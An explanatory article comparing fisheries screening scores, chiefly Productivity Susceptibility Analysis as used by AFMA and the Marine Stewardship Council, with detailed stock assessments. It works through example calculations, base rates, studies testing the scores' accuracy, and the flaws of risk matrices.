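# Quick screening scores and detailed risk analysis when data are limited

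## What is the difference between a screening score and a detailed risk analysis?

When data are scarce, assessors can judge a risk in two broad ways. They can compute a screening score by applying fixed rules to a few facts that are easy to observe or judge. Or they can do a detailed analysis, which models how the harm would arise and uses data on the particular case to estimate how likely or how large it would be. Fisheries managers have used both since the early 2000s, sometimes on the same species, so fishing is a good example for comparing them.

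In the otter trawl fishery off south-eastern Australia, boats tow nets at depths of 20 to 1,300 metres between Sydney and the coast near Adelaide. In 2005 the fishery had 76 active vessels, which landed about 19,000 tonnes of fish. Hobday, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Ecological risk assessment for the effects of fishing*, list 600 species that the fishing might harm. Managers set quotas for 34 species and stocks (a stock is a population that managers treat as one unit). Many of the others are bycatch, animals that the boats did not set out to catch, and often there is no record even of how many are caught. Such gaps in the data are normal. Hordyk and Carruthers (2018), in *A quantitative evaluation of a qualitative risk assessment framework*, note that most fish stocks have no quantitative stock assessment, while Australian law still requires managers to show that their fisheries are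 ecologically sustainable.

One of the 600 is the spiny pipehorse, a protected relative of the seahorse that sometimes gets tangled in the gear. Observers recorded 40 of them in 2004. A stock assessment requires estimates of how many pipehorses there are, how many the nets kill each year, and what death rate the population can withstand, none of which scientists can work out from 40 sightings. A screening score uses the age at which a pipehorse first breeds, how many eggs it produces, how much of its range lies inside the fishing grounds, and whether it survives if the crew throws it back. Scientists can find much of this in published databases or ask an expert for a fair guess. The pipehorse scored as high risk on these measures.

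That rating came from Productivity Susceptibility Analysis (PSA), a score that combines how fast a population recovers with how exposed it is to fishing. The current guide of the Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA), *Fisheries Management Paper 14* (2024), describes PSA as a measure of relative potential risk, which helps managers see which species in a catch are potentially at higher risk than others. PSA cannot estimate how much of a stock is left or the probability that overfishing is occurring. A stock assessment is an attempt to estimate both, with a margin of error.

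Both methods produce numbers, but only the detailed analysis estimates a real quantity in the sea. Some methods fall between the two, such as Sustainability Assessment for Fishing Effects (SAFE). SAFE uses much the same facts as PSA, but the assessor uses them to estimate a rough death rate from fishing and compares it with the rate the species could sustain. SAFE does not need catch records and is cruder than a full stock assessment, but it produces a rate that someone with better data could check.

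### The three levels of the Australian framework

Doing 600 stock assessments for one trawl fishery is impractical. The usual solution is tiered assessment, in which assessors screen every case quickly and analyze in more detail only those that the screen does not clear. Hobday and colleagues developed a three-level procedure of this kind, and Australian assessors applied it to 31 fisheries between 2004 and 2007, counting each type of gear separately.

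Level 1 is expert judgement of consequences. The assessors first list everything the fishery does that could cause harm, from hauling nets to dropping anchor. The trawl fishery did 26 of the 32 activities on the checklist. They then consider five broad groups: target species, bycatch, protected species, habitats and ecological communities. For each activity, fishers, managers, scientists and conservation groups help to pick the most vulnerable member of the group, imagine a plausible worst case, and score the consequence from 1 (negligible) to 6 (extreme). A score of 3 or more sends the whole group to Level 2. This method assumes that if the most vulnerable species is in little danger, the rest are in even less, which holds only if the experts have picked the right species. In the trawl fishery, all five groups went on to Level 2. Of the 31 fisheries, only one, a squid fishery, stopped at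 Level 1.

At Level 2, assessors look at species one at a time, and the original framework used PSA to do this. They mark each species from 1 to 3 on seven attributes of productivity and four of susceptibility, then combine the marks into a single score. Where information is missing, they enter a 3, the worst mark. This precautionary default means that missing information alone can move a species up the list. In the trawl fishery, 159 of the 600 species were rated high risk, including four seabirds rated that way because information was lacking.

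Level 3 is the quantitative assessment, which models the population and treats uncertainty explicitly. For the trawl fishery, the scientists used SAFE, which then counted as a Level 3 method, and it left 25 species in the higher risk categories. Hobday and colleagues present the sequence of 600, 159 and 25 as an illustration of how efficient the screening is. The sequence broadly shows this, but the SAFE run covered 411 species, far more than PSA had flagged, and left out the protected ones, so it did not simply narrow down the PSA list.

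A high score does not always require a more detailed assessment. AFMA tells its managers to ask whether the next assessment would cost more than dealing with the risk, and whether the high rating reflects danger or only missing data. Sometimes it is better to act on the risk without further assessment. Managers of the trawl fishery closed large areas deeper than 700 metres, partly to let orange roughy, a depleted fish, recover and partly to protect deepwater sharks in the high-risk group.

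Since 2011, AFMA has moved SAFE to Level 2, where it is now the preferred method. Assessors use PSA when they lack the data for SAFE or when SAFE does not suit the animal's biology, as with birds that breed in colonies. Species that already have a regular stock assessment skip the first two levels. As a result, Australia now uses PSA mainly for protected species and invertebrates, for which there is often the least other evidence to check the score against.

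### Errors and base rates

PSA also rated the Australian fur seal as high risk. The seal breeds slowly, and the trawlers caught it in significant numbers. But its population had been growing rapidly for years, and Hobday and colleagues did not consider fishing a major risk to it. Rating a safe case as dangerous is called a false positive, and rating a dangerous case as safe is called a false negative.

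In a tiered system, a false negative is much more serious than a false positive. A false positive wastes some effort, but the next level will probably correct it, whereas a species wrongly cleared drops out of the process and no later stage can catch the mistake. Hobday and colleagues give this as their reason for making the early levels favour false positives, which they do mainly through the precautionary default. AFMA has since added a second look, in which assessors consider evidence that PSA leaves out, such as catch limits already in force. For PSA, they do this only for species rated high risk. AFMA notes that the second look could in theory also find species that PSA has wrongly cleared, but assessors don't use it that way.

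Two figures describe how well a screen sorts cases. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it clears. To judge how far to trust a particular result, an assessor also needs the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 of 1,000 stocks are in danger, and that a screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%.

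| | In danger | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Cleared | 10 | 630 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only a quarter of the flagged stocks (90 of 360) are in danger, although the screen flags nine in ten of the stocks that are in danger. A cleared stock is very likely safe, since only 10 of 640 (about 1.6%) are in danger.

If half of the 1,000 stocks were in danger instead, the same screen would flag 450 of the 500 dangerous stocks and miss 50, and it would clear 350 of the 500 safe ones. Of the 400 stocks it cleared, 50 would be in danger, or one in eight. A low score would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than before. An assessor who moves a screen from healthy fisheries to badly overfished ones could trust low scores too much without noticing.

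### Ranking, clearing and giving a verdict

How accurate a score has to be depends on how people use it. The least demanding use is to rank cases for further study. PSA grew out of a method for doing this. Hordyk and Carruthers recount how Australian researchers ranked 411 bycatch species from a northern prawn fishery by risk, so that managers would know where to look first. For ranking, only the order has to be roughly right, so it does no harm if every species scores too high by the same amount.

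A score has to be more reliable to clear a species than to flag one. When PSA puts a species at low risk, AFMA treats it as not at risk from that fishery and ends its assessment. The position of the cut-off matters here, because a species that is actually at risk but scores just below it gets no further attention until the next review, which can be about five years away. False alarms still do little damage, since flagged species are assessed further.

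The most demanding use of a screening score is as the final verdict. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) runs a well-known label for sustainable seafood, and independent certifiers assess fisheries against its standard. Its default assessment relies on measured stock status and impacts. For fisheries without such data, it has a set of screening methods called the Risk-Based Framework (RBF), which includes PSA. MSC explains that certifiers use the resulting score just as they would a default one: below 60 the fishery fails, from 60 to 79 it passes on condition that it improves, and at 80 or above it passes outright. Under the 2023 rules (MSC, 2023), certifiers use PSA alone to score the fishery's effect on a non-target species that lacks data. For the target stock, they must add a second method that uses whatever trend data there are.

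A certifier needs an absolute score to pass or fail a fishery, because how a species ranks against others in the same catch doesn't justify either decision. PSA was not designed to provide such a score. According to AFMA, the PSA cut-offs for low, medium and high risk divide the range of possible scores into equal thirds, and none of them relates directly to the actual state of a population. Hobday and colleagues add that PSA results are not strictly comparable between fisheries, yet a certifier has to compare fisheries against a common standard. MSC converts PSA results to its own scale before applying the pass mark, but the conversion cannot add information about the stock.

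Using the score as the verdict also leaves no later stage to correct its errors. The 270 false alarms in the table above are tolerable if they lead to further studies. If the score is the verdict, 270 sound fisheries fail, and the ten bad ones it missed carry a label. MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions*, which are open for public comment until 8 December 2026, respond to findings that the RBF was too cautious in some situations and not cautious enough in others.

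Researchers disagree about whether anyone should use PSA in this way. Hordyk and Carruthers quote a US government toolbox that presents an extended version of PSA as a way to assess how vulnerable stocks are to overfishing. They also cite other scientists who hold that PSA scores are only relative and that nobody should use them to argue for or against a fishery's sustainability. FisheryProgress, a website that tracks projects to improve fisheries, relies mainly on PSA together with population or catch trends when it scores data-limited stocks, but acknowledges that this does not directly assess stock status. The practical argument for using PSA this way is that, when the data do not exist, a certifier who may not use a screening score can only turn the fishery away.

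### Which way the scale runs

These scales run in opposite directions. A high PSA score means high risk, while a high score in MSC certification means good performance, so a fishery wants a low PSA score and a high MSC score. Certifiers convert PSA scores into MSC scores. In the extended US version of PSA, a 3 for productivity means a fast-recovering population and low risk, but a 3 for susceptibility still means high risk. The word "positive" is also misleading, because a positive screening result is bad for the fishery. Here, a favourable score means the result that the assessed party wants, whether it is high or low.

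This raises the questions of when a screening score can be final and who decides which method counts. AFMA can end an assessment on a low PSA score, and MSC can use a converted score to decide whether a fishery passes. The choice of method matters because two methods can give different answers about the same stock, and the fishery has an obvious interest in the more favourable one. Both bodies settle at least part of this choice in advance. AFMA tells assessors to apply either PSA or SAFE to a species, never both, and to try SAFE first where the data allow. The 2023 MSC rules contain a trigger rule, which is a test fixed beforehand to determine the method. For target stocks, certifiers use the RBF when there are no reference points for judging the stock's status, and they may not switch methods after the date of their visit to the fishery.

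## How does a screening score turn a few facts into a risk rating?

PSA reduces eleven marks to one number. The table below shows how an assessor would choose the marks for a hypothetical fish that a trawl fishery catches to sell. The cut-offs come from MSC's 2023 rules, and those for age at maturity and number of eggs match the Australian cut-offs that Hordyk and Carruthers quote.

| Attribute | Mark of 1 | Mark of 2 | Mark of 3 | This fish | Mark |
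|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Productivity** | | | | | |
| Age at maturity | under 5 years | 5–15 years | over 15 years | 3 years | 1 |
| Maximum size | under 100 cm | 100–300 cm | over 300 cm | 70 cm | 1 |
| Maximum age | under 10 years | 10–25 years | over 25 years | 14 years | 2 |
| Eggs per year | over 20,000 | 100–20,000 | under 100 | 15,000 | 2 |
| Size at maturity | under 40 cm | 40–200 cm | over 200 cm | 35 cm | 1 |
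| Breeding | sheds eggs into open water | lays eggs on the seabed | bears live young | lays eggs on the seabed | 2 |
| Trophic level | under 2.75 | 2.75–3.25 | over 3.25 | 2.6 | 1 |
| **Susceptibility** | | | | | |
| Overlap of fishing with the stock's range | under 10% | 10–30% | over 30% | 40% | 3 |
| Chance of meeting the gear | low | medium | high | high | 3 |
| Hauls that catch immature fish | under 5% | 5–50% | over 50% | 20% | 2 |
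| Fish that go back alive and survive | over 66% | 33–66% | under 33% | none, the crew keeps them | 3 |

Trophic level is an animal's place in the food chain, about 2 for a plant-eater and above 4 for a top predator. The row on immature fish is simplified, because MSC has assessors give a second mark for whether very young fish can escape the net, then average the two marks and round up.

The productivity score, P, is the ordinary average of its seven marks. The susceptibility score, S, is the geometric mean of its four marks, which the assessor finds by multiplying them together and taking the fourth root. The overall vulnerability score, V, combines P and S using Pythagoras' theorem. If P and S are the axes of a graph, V is the fish's distance from the zero point.

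P = (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1) ÷ 7 = 1.43

S = ⁴√(3 × 3 × 2 × 3) = ⁴√54 = 2.71

V = √(P² + S²) = √(1.43² + 2.71²) = 3.06

V runs from 1.41, when every mark is 1, to 4.24, when every mark is 3. A species is at low risk if V is below 2.64 and at high risk if V is above 3.18. This fish's V is between those thresholds, so it is at medium risk.

The score multiplies the susceptibility marks because several things have to happen before fishing kills a fish. The net has to be in the right area and at the right depth, it has to hold the fish, and the caught fish has to die. If one of these rarely happens, the others matter much less. If the nets covered only 5% of this fish's range, its overlap mark would fall from 3 to 1, lowering S to 2.06 and V to 2.51, which is low risk. With an ordinary average, S would be 2.25 and V 2.67, which is still medium risk.

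Researchers disagree about which mean to use. Hordyk and Carruthers report that supporters of the geometric mean think a low mark on one attribute can make a stock practically invulnerable to fishing, while supporters of the ordinary average think the geometric mean underestimates susceptibility. The geometric mean lowers S less than its supporters' argument suggests, because the lowest mark is 1, not 0. A stock that the nets never reach would still have an S of 2.28 if its other three marks were 3.

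The cut-offs at 2.64 and 3.18 divide the area of the graph into thirds. Grewelle, Mansfield and colleagues (2021), in *Redefining risk in data-poor fisheries*, show that they do not divide the possible scores into thirds, as is usually claimed, because species do not spread evenly over that area. An average of seven marks usually lands near the middle, just as the total of seven dice does. There are 177,147 possible sets of marks, and if each mark is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, about 39% of the sets come out as low risk, 48% as medium and 13% as high. Scores cluster more tightly around the middle as assessors add attributes. Grewelle and colleagues therefore propose cut-offs that change with the number of attributes and the type of mean. When they applied these to 302 species from five studies, about a third changed category.

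### Missing facts

Suppose nobody has studied when the invented fish matures, so its age and size at maturity are both unknown. The precautionary default raises both marks from 1 to 3. P then rises from 1.43 to 2.00 and V from 3.06 to 3.37, which puts the fish at high risk although nothing about the fish or the fishery has changed. If only one of the two were unknown, V would be 3.21, which is also high risk.

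The extended US version of PSA handles missing data differently. Patrick, Spencer and colleagues (2010) describe it in *Using productivity and susceptibility indices to assess the vulnerability of United States fish stocks*. They built it for the US National Marine Fisheries Service, with 10 attributes for productivity and 12 for susceptibility. If assessors know nothing about an attribute, they leave it out and average the rest. They also grade the evidence behind each attribute from 1 (plentiful data on the stock itself) to 5 (no data at all), and report the average grade beside the risk score. An average above 3.5 counts as poor data quality. In a trial on 162 stocks, assessors could score each attribute for 88% of the stocks on average, but could score seasonal migration for only 37%.

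Leaving out the two unknown marks and keeping the rest of the standard formula gives the invented fish a V of 3.15, which is close to its true score and still medium risk. But missing facts can also make a fish look safer than it is. If the invented fish's unknown facts were instead its maximum age and number of eggs, which both earned a 2, the remaining marks would average 1.2 and V would be 2.96, below the score with complete data.

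Patrick and colleagues object to the precautionary default because a manager cannot tell whether a high score means that the species is in danger or that nobody has studied it. The two cases call for different responses, since more research will help a poorly studied species but will not by itself help one that the fishery is wiping out.

Supporters of the default argue that it makes errors predictable. A new fact can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, because 3 is already the worst score. A species can't get a low score just because nobody has studied it. The default also gives a fishery that wants a better score a reason to pay for research. MSC tells assessors that further studies could lower scores that are high only for lack of information.

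The better treatment depends on who uses the result. A scientist deciding what to study next can use both a risk score and a data grade, and would lose information if they were merged. A certifier applying a pass mark uses one number. If that number ignores missing data, a stock could pass because of a few well-known facts, despite a poor data grade. The default is therefore safer for certification, though it will fail some sound fisheries.

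### Converting the score for certification

MSC uses the precautionary default too, and converts V to its own scale with this formula:

MSC score = −11.965V² + 32.28V + 78.259

MSC obtained the formula by drawing a curve through three chosen points. The lowest possible V, 1.41, becomes 100. The boundary between low and medium risk, 2.64, becomes 80, and the boundary between medium and high, 3.18, becomes 60. These two boundaries, which Grewelle and colleagues criticize, therefore determine whether a species passes. A low-risk species passes outright, a medium-risk species passes on condition that the fishery improves, and a high-risk species fails.

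For the invented fish with complete data, V is 3.06 and the formula gives a score of 65, a pass with conditions. With the two facts unknown, V is 3.37 and the score is 51, a fail.

But MSC calculates V slightly differently from the standard method. According to its guidance, the assessor multiplies the four susceptibility marks and rescales the product from a range of 1 to 81 to a range of 1 to 3, without taking a fourth root. The simplest reading is that the rescaling is a straight line, which gives S = 1 + (product − 1) ÷ 40. For the invented fish, the product is 54, so S is 2.33 instead of 2.71, and all the later numbers change.

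| | V with geometric mean | Converted score | V with rescaled product | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts known | 3.06 | 65 (conditions) | 2.73 | 77 (conditions) |
| Two facts missing | 3.37 | 51 (fail) | 3.07 | 65 (conditions) |

So the fish with missing facts fails under one rule and passes under the other, on the same evidence. Rescaling favours the fishery because most products of the marks are small compared with 81. If every set of marks were equally likely, only about 3% would score above 3.18, compared with 13% under the geometric mean. In practice, target species get higher marks than that assumes, because MSC's default mark is 3 for their chance of meeting the gear, and also for deaths after capture when the crew keeps the catch. Still, someone who reads that MSC uses PSA and applies the standard formula could get the wrong verdict.

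MSC uses a separate formula, −5.8V² + 6.9V + 105, for the performance indicator that covers endangered and protected species and other animals such as seabirds and whales. MSC says this reflects the level of precaution it expects for these animals, yet the formula gives a higher score than the one for ordinary fish at every possible V. For example, a V of 3.37 gives an ordinary fish 51 points, which fails, but gives one of these animals 62, which passes with conditions. This may be partly because air-breathing animals start with a 3 on three of the four susceptibility attributes, and assessors can lower these only with evidence, so V tends to be high to begin with.

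For a target stock, certifiers combine the converted PSA score with the score from a consequence analysis, which rates any evidence of how fishing has changed the stock. If either score is below 60, the fishery fails. Otherwise the final score is the average of the two, but it must stay below 80 if either score is below 80. For example, a PSA score of 65 and a consequence score of 100 average 82.5, but the fishery gets just under 80 and still has to meet conditions.

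Assessors may also raise or lower a score by up to 10 points if they have further information and explain why, so the invented fish's 51 could become a 61. MSC's *Fisheries Standard Toolbox Review*, which went out for comment in July 2025, acknowledged that some of the RBF's thresholds needed recalibrating and proposed an optional extra step for adjusting PSA scores. Under MSC's proposals now open for comment, assessors scoring non-target species and habitats would instead weigh the RBF result against any other reliable evidence, with no fixed number of points. MSC expects to publish the new standard in September 2027.

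### The choices behind the number

A PSA rating depends on someone's choice of attributes, bins (the ranges that earn a 1, 2 or 3), weights, rule for combining scores, and cut-offs. Changing any of these can change a species' rating without any new information about the species. The result can look more objective than it is because everyone who follows the same version does the same arithmetic.

Patrick and colleagues began with about 75 attributes that earlier work had recommended. They removed those that seemed redundant or irrelevant, voted on the remaining 35, and ended with 22 after adding a few more. Their list includes whether managers set catch limits, which is not among the standard eleven attributes, so a well-run fishery gets credit for this in the US version but not in the Australian one. More attributes do not necessarily make a score more accurate, and Patrick and colleagues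 cite a finding by Hobday and colleagues that using more than six per index adds little.

One reason is that many attributes overlap. Long-lived fish usually also mature late, so they collect several high marks for nearly the same fact. Other attributes are informative in only one direction. A fish that lays very few eggs is almost certainly slow to recover, but the standard score gives a fish that lays millions a 1 even though it may not recover quickly, because most of the young may die.

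The boundaries between scores can matter as much as the attributes. A fish that matures at four and a half years gets the safest score for age at maturity in the Australian version, where the boundaries are 5 and 15 years, and the riskiest in the US version, where they are 2 and 4. Hobday and colleagues set their boundaries for an Australian fishery and advised others to adjust them. Patrick and colleagues looked for boundaries that divided more than 140 US stocks into clearly different groups. Both are reasonable ways to sort the fish in a particular region, but a score of 3 in one version is not equivalent to a 3 in the other.

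An assessor also has to decide what to count. MSC scores a net on how often it catches immature fish, not on how many it catches. A net scores 3 if 70% of its hauls contain a few young fish, but 1 if only 1% of its hauls contain them, even if those hauls are 80% young fish. Much of the value of a rule like this is that it is easy to apply consistently, but it can misjudge a fishery that causes its damage in a few very bad hauls.

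The standard PSA gives every productivity attribute the same weight, which is itself a choice. The US version lets assessors weight each attribute from 0 to 4. For Atlantic sharks, assessors gave the top weight to the population's natural growth rate and ignored how regularly young fish survive to join the stock. Six shark species got different productivity scores in the Atlantic and Hawaiian assessments. Patrick and colleagues explain this partly by differences in biology between the regions and partly by the weights. The US scientists advise assessors to weight attributes by their relevance rather than by the quality of the data. Hordyk and Carruthers note that others have declined to use weights, some because they considered all attributes equally important and some because they saw no consistent way to set them.

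The rule for combining P and S can reverse the order of two species, so it matters even if assessors only want a ranking. The standard PSA measures V from the zero point of the graph, where no species can be, since the lowest mark is 1. The US version measures it from the safest corner, so a species with the best possible marks scores zero. Suppose one species has a P and S of 2 each and another has a P of 1 and an S of 2.6, using the standard scale for both versions. The first is riskier when V is measured from zero (2.83 against 2.79), but the second is riskier when V is measured from the safest corner (1.60 against 1.41).

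Patrick and colleagues did not set general cut-offs for their version because the scores had no natural breaks. They recommend that managers and scientists agree on cut-offs for each fishery. This works for an agency setting its own priorities, but not for MSC, which needs one standard for every fishery.

### Risk matrices

Companies, hospitals and government agencies often use a simpler screening score, the risk matrix. The assessor puts a hazard into one category for how likely it is and another for how severe it would be, then reads the rating from a grid. Here is an invented one for financial losses:

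| | Minor (under $10,000) | Moderate ($10,000 to $1 million) | Major (over $1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (over 10% a year) | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (1% to 10% a year) | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely (under 1% a year) | Low | Low | Medium |

The grid has only two attributes and a rating written in each cell instead of a formula, but its designer makes the same choices: where "possible" becomes "likely", whether a severe but unlikely loss matters as much as a small but frequent one, and how many cells to call high.

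Sorting probabilities and costs into bins can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one. Suppose a warehouse has a 9% chance each year of a fire that would cost $900,000, and an 11% chance of a burglary that would cost $11,000. The fire is "possible" and "moderate", so its rating is medium. The burglary is "likely" and "moderate", so its rating is high. But the average yearly loss (probability times cost) is $81,000 for the fire and $1,210 for the burglary, so the lower-rated fire costs about 67 times as much on average. Moving the boundary from 10% to 8% would fix this pair, but two hazards on either side of 8% could then be ranked in the wrong order.

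## How accurate have screening scores proved?

The fire and the burglary are one example of how a score can put two risks in the wrong order. To find out how often that happens, researchers have compared scores with other measures of the danger, taken from simulated populations, fuller assessments and records of what happened later. Hordyk and Carruthers counted more than 1,000 populations that assessors had scored with PSA by 2018, but very few attempts to test whether the scores were right.

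### PSA on simulated fish

Hordyk and Carruthers tested PSA on simulated fish populations, so they knew exactly what happened to each one. They converted PSA scores into settings for an age-structured model, a standard fisheries model that tracks the number of fish at each age, their growth and breeding, and how many die each year.

Some attributes were easy to translate. For a score of 3 on age at maturity, the researchers picked an age at random between 15 and 30 years. They calculated the natural death rate from maximum age, assuming that 1% of fish live that long. For overlap, they divided the sea into two areas and let the boats fish in only one. Other attributes were harder. They found no clear account of how egg numbers or breeding method should affect a population, so they replaced both with steepness, a measure of how well a depleted stock replenishes itself. They also dropped trophic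 level. This left nine attributes for the standard PSA and twelve for their version of the extended US one.

Nine attributes with three possible marks each make 19,683 combinations. Hordyk and Carruthers sampled 640 of them, spread evenly over the range of P and S, and ran 100 simulations of each. Each run covered 50 years of past fishing, then 50 more at an exploitation rate (roughly, the share of the fish that boats take each year) of 20%, 40% or 60%. They also varied how depleted the stock was after the first 50 years. They measured risk as the share of runs in which the breeding stock ended below a limit, such as half the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. With three limits and two ways of averaging the susceptibility marks, they had 72 sets of conditions.

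Nobody had stated what probability a "high risk" PSA score represents, so Hordyk and Carruthers chose their own bands. They defined low risk as below 33% and high risk as above 66%, then counted how often PSA put a stock in the right band.

The standard PSA was right at most 67% of the time, when fishing was light, the stock was moderately depleted and S was calculated as an ordinary average. It was right less than half the time when fishing was heavier, the stock began in medium or good condition and S was calculated as a geometric mean, as the standard PSA does. The extended version was right 52% to 66% of the time. A random guess among three categories would be right only a third of the time, so Hordyk and Carruthers are a little unfair to call a success rate below 50% worse than a coin toss. But for stocks that were really at medium risk, the standard PSA was right just 22% of the time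 on average, which is worse than random guessing.

The failures were mostly in the middle of the scale. When V was below 2 or above 3.5, it matched the simulated risk reasonably well, though Hordyk and Carruthers suspect that people could spot such cases without a formal score. Between 2.5 and 3.5, where most real stocks score, the probability of ending below the limit ranged from 0 to 1, even among stocks with the same V. The 67% is probably higher than PSA would achieve on an ordinary list of species, because the simulated sample was spread evenly and included many extreme cases.

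The test also gave PSA an advantage by assuming that assessors knew every fact perfectly. But a defender of PSA could object that the attributes left out might have helped, and Hordyk and Carruthers invite anyone who thinks so to show how much. The test did not assess the precautionary default, since no facts were missing.

PSA errs partly because it gives all its attributes equal weight. In the simulations, susceptibility mattered more than productivity. The best single predictor was selectivity, which here compares the size at which fish are caught with the size at which they breed. If boats caught only fish big enough to breed, the risk stayed fairly low whatever the other scores were. Size at maturity alone predicted almost nothing. Weak attributes also diluted the effect of strong ones. In a trial of the extended PSA under heavy fishing, a score with only three attributes was more accurate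 overall than one with all twelve. Using four attributes raised the success rate for medium-risk stocks from 41% to 59%.

Fulton, Bulman and colleagues (2019) defend PSA as a relative index in *Ecological Risk Assessment Global Review*, a study by the Australian science agency CSIRO. They note that very low scores do go with low risk and very high scores with high risk. They add that models of the kind used in the simulations often predict real fisheries poorly. This is a good reason not to treat 67% or 22% as PSA's accuracy in real fisheries, but it isn't evidence that PSA does any better there. They also conclude from the simulations that the standard PSA tends to underestimate risk, and they accept that it will miss some high-risk species even when assessors score every missing fact as a 3.

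### PSA against stock assessments

Comparisons with real stocks suggest the opposite. In *Ecological risk assessments for the effects of fishing*, Zhou, Hobday and colleagues (2016) checked PSA and SAFE results for Australian stocks against full stock assessments and the government's Fishery Status Reports, which classify stocks by whether overfishing is occurring.

SAFE does less rounding than PSA. It multiplies the share of a stock's range that is fished by the chances that a fish there meets the gear, is held by it and dies. For the invented fish in the last section, 40% of the range is fished and SAFE's standard values for the three chances are 1, 0.67 and 1, which gives a death rate from fishing of about 0.27. One of SAFE's formulas gives a highest sustainable rate of about 0.28 for a fish with a maximum age of 14, so this fish is just within the limit. If the boats covered 80% of its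 range, the death rate would be 0.54, close to the rate at which the population would eventually die out. PSA gives any overlap above 30% a mark of 3, so V would be 3.06 in both cases. Fulton and colleagues describe this problem more generally, noting that the susceptibility score is already at its maximum once the death rate from fishing reaches about 0.1.

| Compared with | Method | Stocks | Risk rated too high | Risk rated too low |
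|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status reports | PSA | 26 | 27% | 0% |
| Status reports | SAFE | 59 | 3% | 5% |
| Stock assessments | PSA | 18 | 50% | 0% |
| Stock assessments | SAFE | 18 | 11% | 0% |

All of PSA's errors were false alarms. Zhou and colleagues, who include developers of both methods, conclude that PSA may be too precautionary even for a screening method. SAFE made far fewer errors, but when checked against the status reports, more than half of its errors underestimated the risk. The status-report checks did not cover the same stocks for both methods, so the difference between PSA's 27% error rate and SAFE's 8% is only a rough guide.

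The zeros are only limited evidence that screening rarely misses a stock in danger. PSA raised a false alarm on nine of the 18 stocks with full assessments, so at most nine were in danger. Even if all nine were, a screen that misses a quarter of such stocks would have about a one in 13 chance of flagging them all. If fewer were in danger, that chance would be higher and the zero would be weaker evidence.

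Hordyk and Carruthers's more basic objection is that the comparison treats the stock assessments as true, although they are themselves model estimates. Edgar (2024), in *Stock Assessment Modes Overstate Sustainability*, notes that complex assessments can have more than 40 parameters and settings, and that uncertainty grows with each one that must be estimated. The study behind that article examined 230 stocks and, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025), raises serious questions about the accuracy of current models. If assessments make stocks look healthier than they are, some of PSA's nine false alarms may have been correct. The comparison shows how often PSA disagrees with an assessment, and in which direction, but cannot by itself show which of them was wrong.

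One likely reason PSA looked too lenient in the simulations and too strict here is that the proportion of populations in trouble differed. The simulated boats kept taking a fixed share of the fish for 50 years, however far the stock fell, and many populations ended up in trouble. Stocks with full assessments are usually valuable, and managers limit the catch, but the standard PSA does not take those limits into account. Neither test covers the species PSA was made for, which have little data and often little management.

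### Moving the cut-offs

Grewelle and colleagues think much of PSA's trouble in the middle of the scale comes from its cut-offs. Their revised version adjusts P and S for how much each would vary by chance, adds them together, and sets the cut-offs so that random marks would put a third of species in each category. The revised score is a probability, which makes studies easier to compare.

The revised method can change the results considerably. With the geometric mean, the standard method rated 34 of 166 North American species as low risk, 91 as medium and 41 as high. The revised method rated 34 as low, 32 as medium and 100 as high. Risk ratings rose on balance in all five studies that Grewelle and colleagues reanalysed.

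Grewelle and colleagues conclude that the standard PSA underestimates risk by up to 35%. That figure is the net share of species that move to a higher risk category under the new method. It does not measure how many stocks were in worse condition than their scores implied. The new cut-offs correct a statistical mistake, but dividing random scores into equal thirds does not show how many stocks are in danger. In a region where nearly every stock is healthy, a third at high risk would be far too many. Compared with Zhou and colleagues' stock assessments, PSA already produces too many false alarms, and a revision that mostly moves species into higher categories could produce more. Grewelle and colleagues recommend a comparison with stock assessments as a next step.

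In *Evaluating species at risk in data-limited fisheries*, Baillargeon, Wynn and colleagues (2026) expand PSA to assess wild reef fish traded for aquariums. They rate most of the bony fish in the trade as sustainable and find that eels, sharks and rays are the most vulnerable. They also compare their scores with those from FishBase, an online database of fish, and argue that its vulnerability tool works poorly for fish that people do not eat, because data on them have gaps. They may well be right, but comparing two sets of scores cannot show that either predicts which reef fish will decline, so the comparison gives little support for calling most of the bony fish sustainable.

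### When a risk matrix is worse than guessing

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. Most of the other pairs share a rating or fall in cells whose ranges of risk overlap. He also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when the more likely hazards tend to be less severe.

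Suppose a company uses a small grid to sort hazards by whether their yearly probability is above or below 50% and whether the loss would be above or below $500,000. It rates a hazard low if both are below their thresholds, medium if one is above its threshold, and high if both are above. Suppose also that, for each of its hazards, the probability plus the loss in millions of dollars equals 0.75.

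| Hazard | Yearly probability | Loss | Rating | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $50,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| B | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| C | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

Hazard B has the lowest rating and the largest average loss. The ratings are also reversed for the other hazards along this line, where every hazard rated low has an average loss of more than $125,000 and every hazard rated medium has an average loss of less than that. Whenever two of these hazards have different ratings, the company would deal with the wrong one first, so it would do better by choosing at random.

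More severe hazards are often less likely, though not always. Workplaces have many cut fingers and few explosions, for example. A grid that rates hazards by likelihood and severity sorts them well when the two rise together, because most hazards then lie along the diagonal from low to high. An assessor therefore needs to know roughly how likelihood and severity are related before trusting the ratings, and someone who knows that much may be able to estimate the losses directly.

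People who defend matrices usually make a more modest claim. Julian Talbot, a security consultant, replied to Cox in *What's Right with Risk Matrices?* that they keep a group's attention on the most important risks and start a discussion that is often more useful than the rating itself. This seems right. A group that argues over whether a fire is "possible" or "likely" may discover that nobody has checked the sprinklers. That is a reason to use a matrix in a meeting, but it doesn't justify letting the colour of a cell decide what gets funded. A matrix can also sort clear extremes, as PSA can, but its errors matter when a decision depends on two hazards in neighbouring cells.

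### Software flaws and actual attacks

Fisheries scientists rarely find out for certain whether a low score was right. Scores are easier to check in computer security, because researchers can see which software flaws attackers go on to use.

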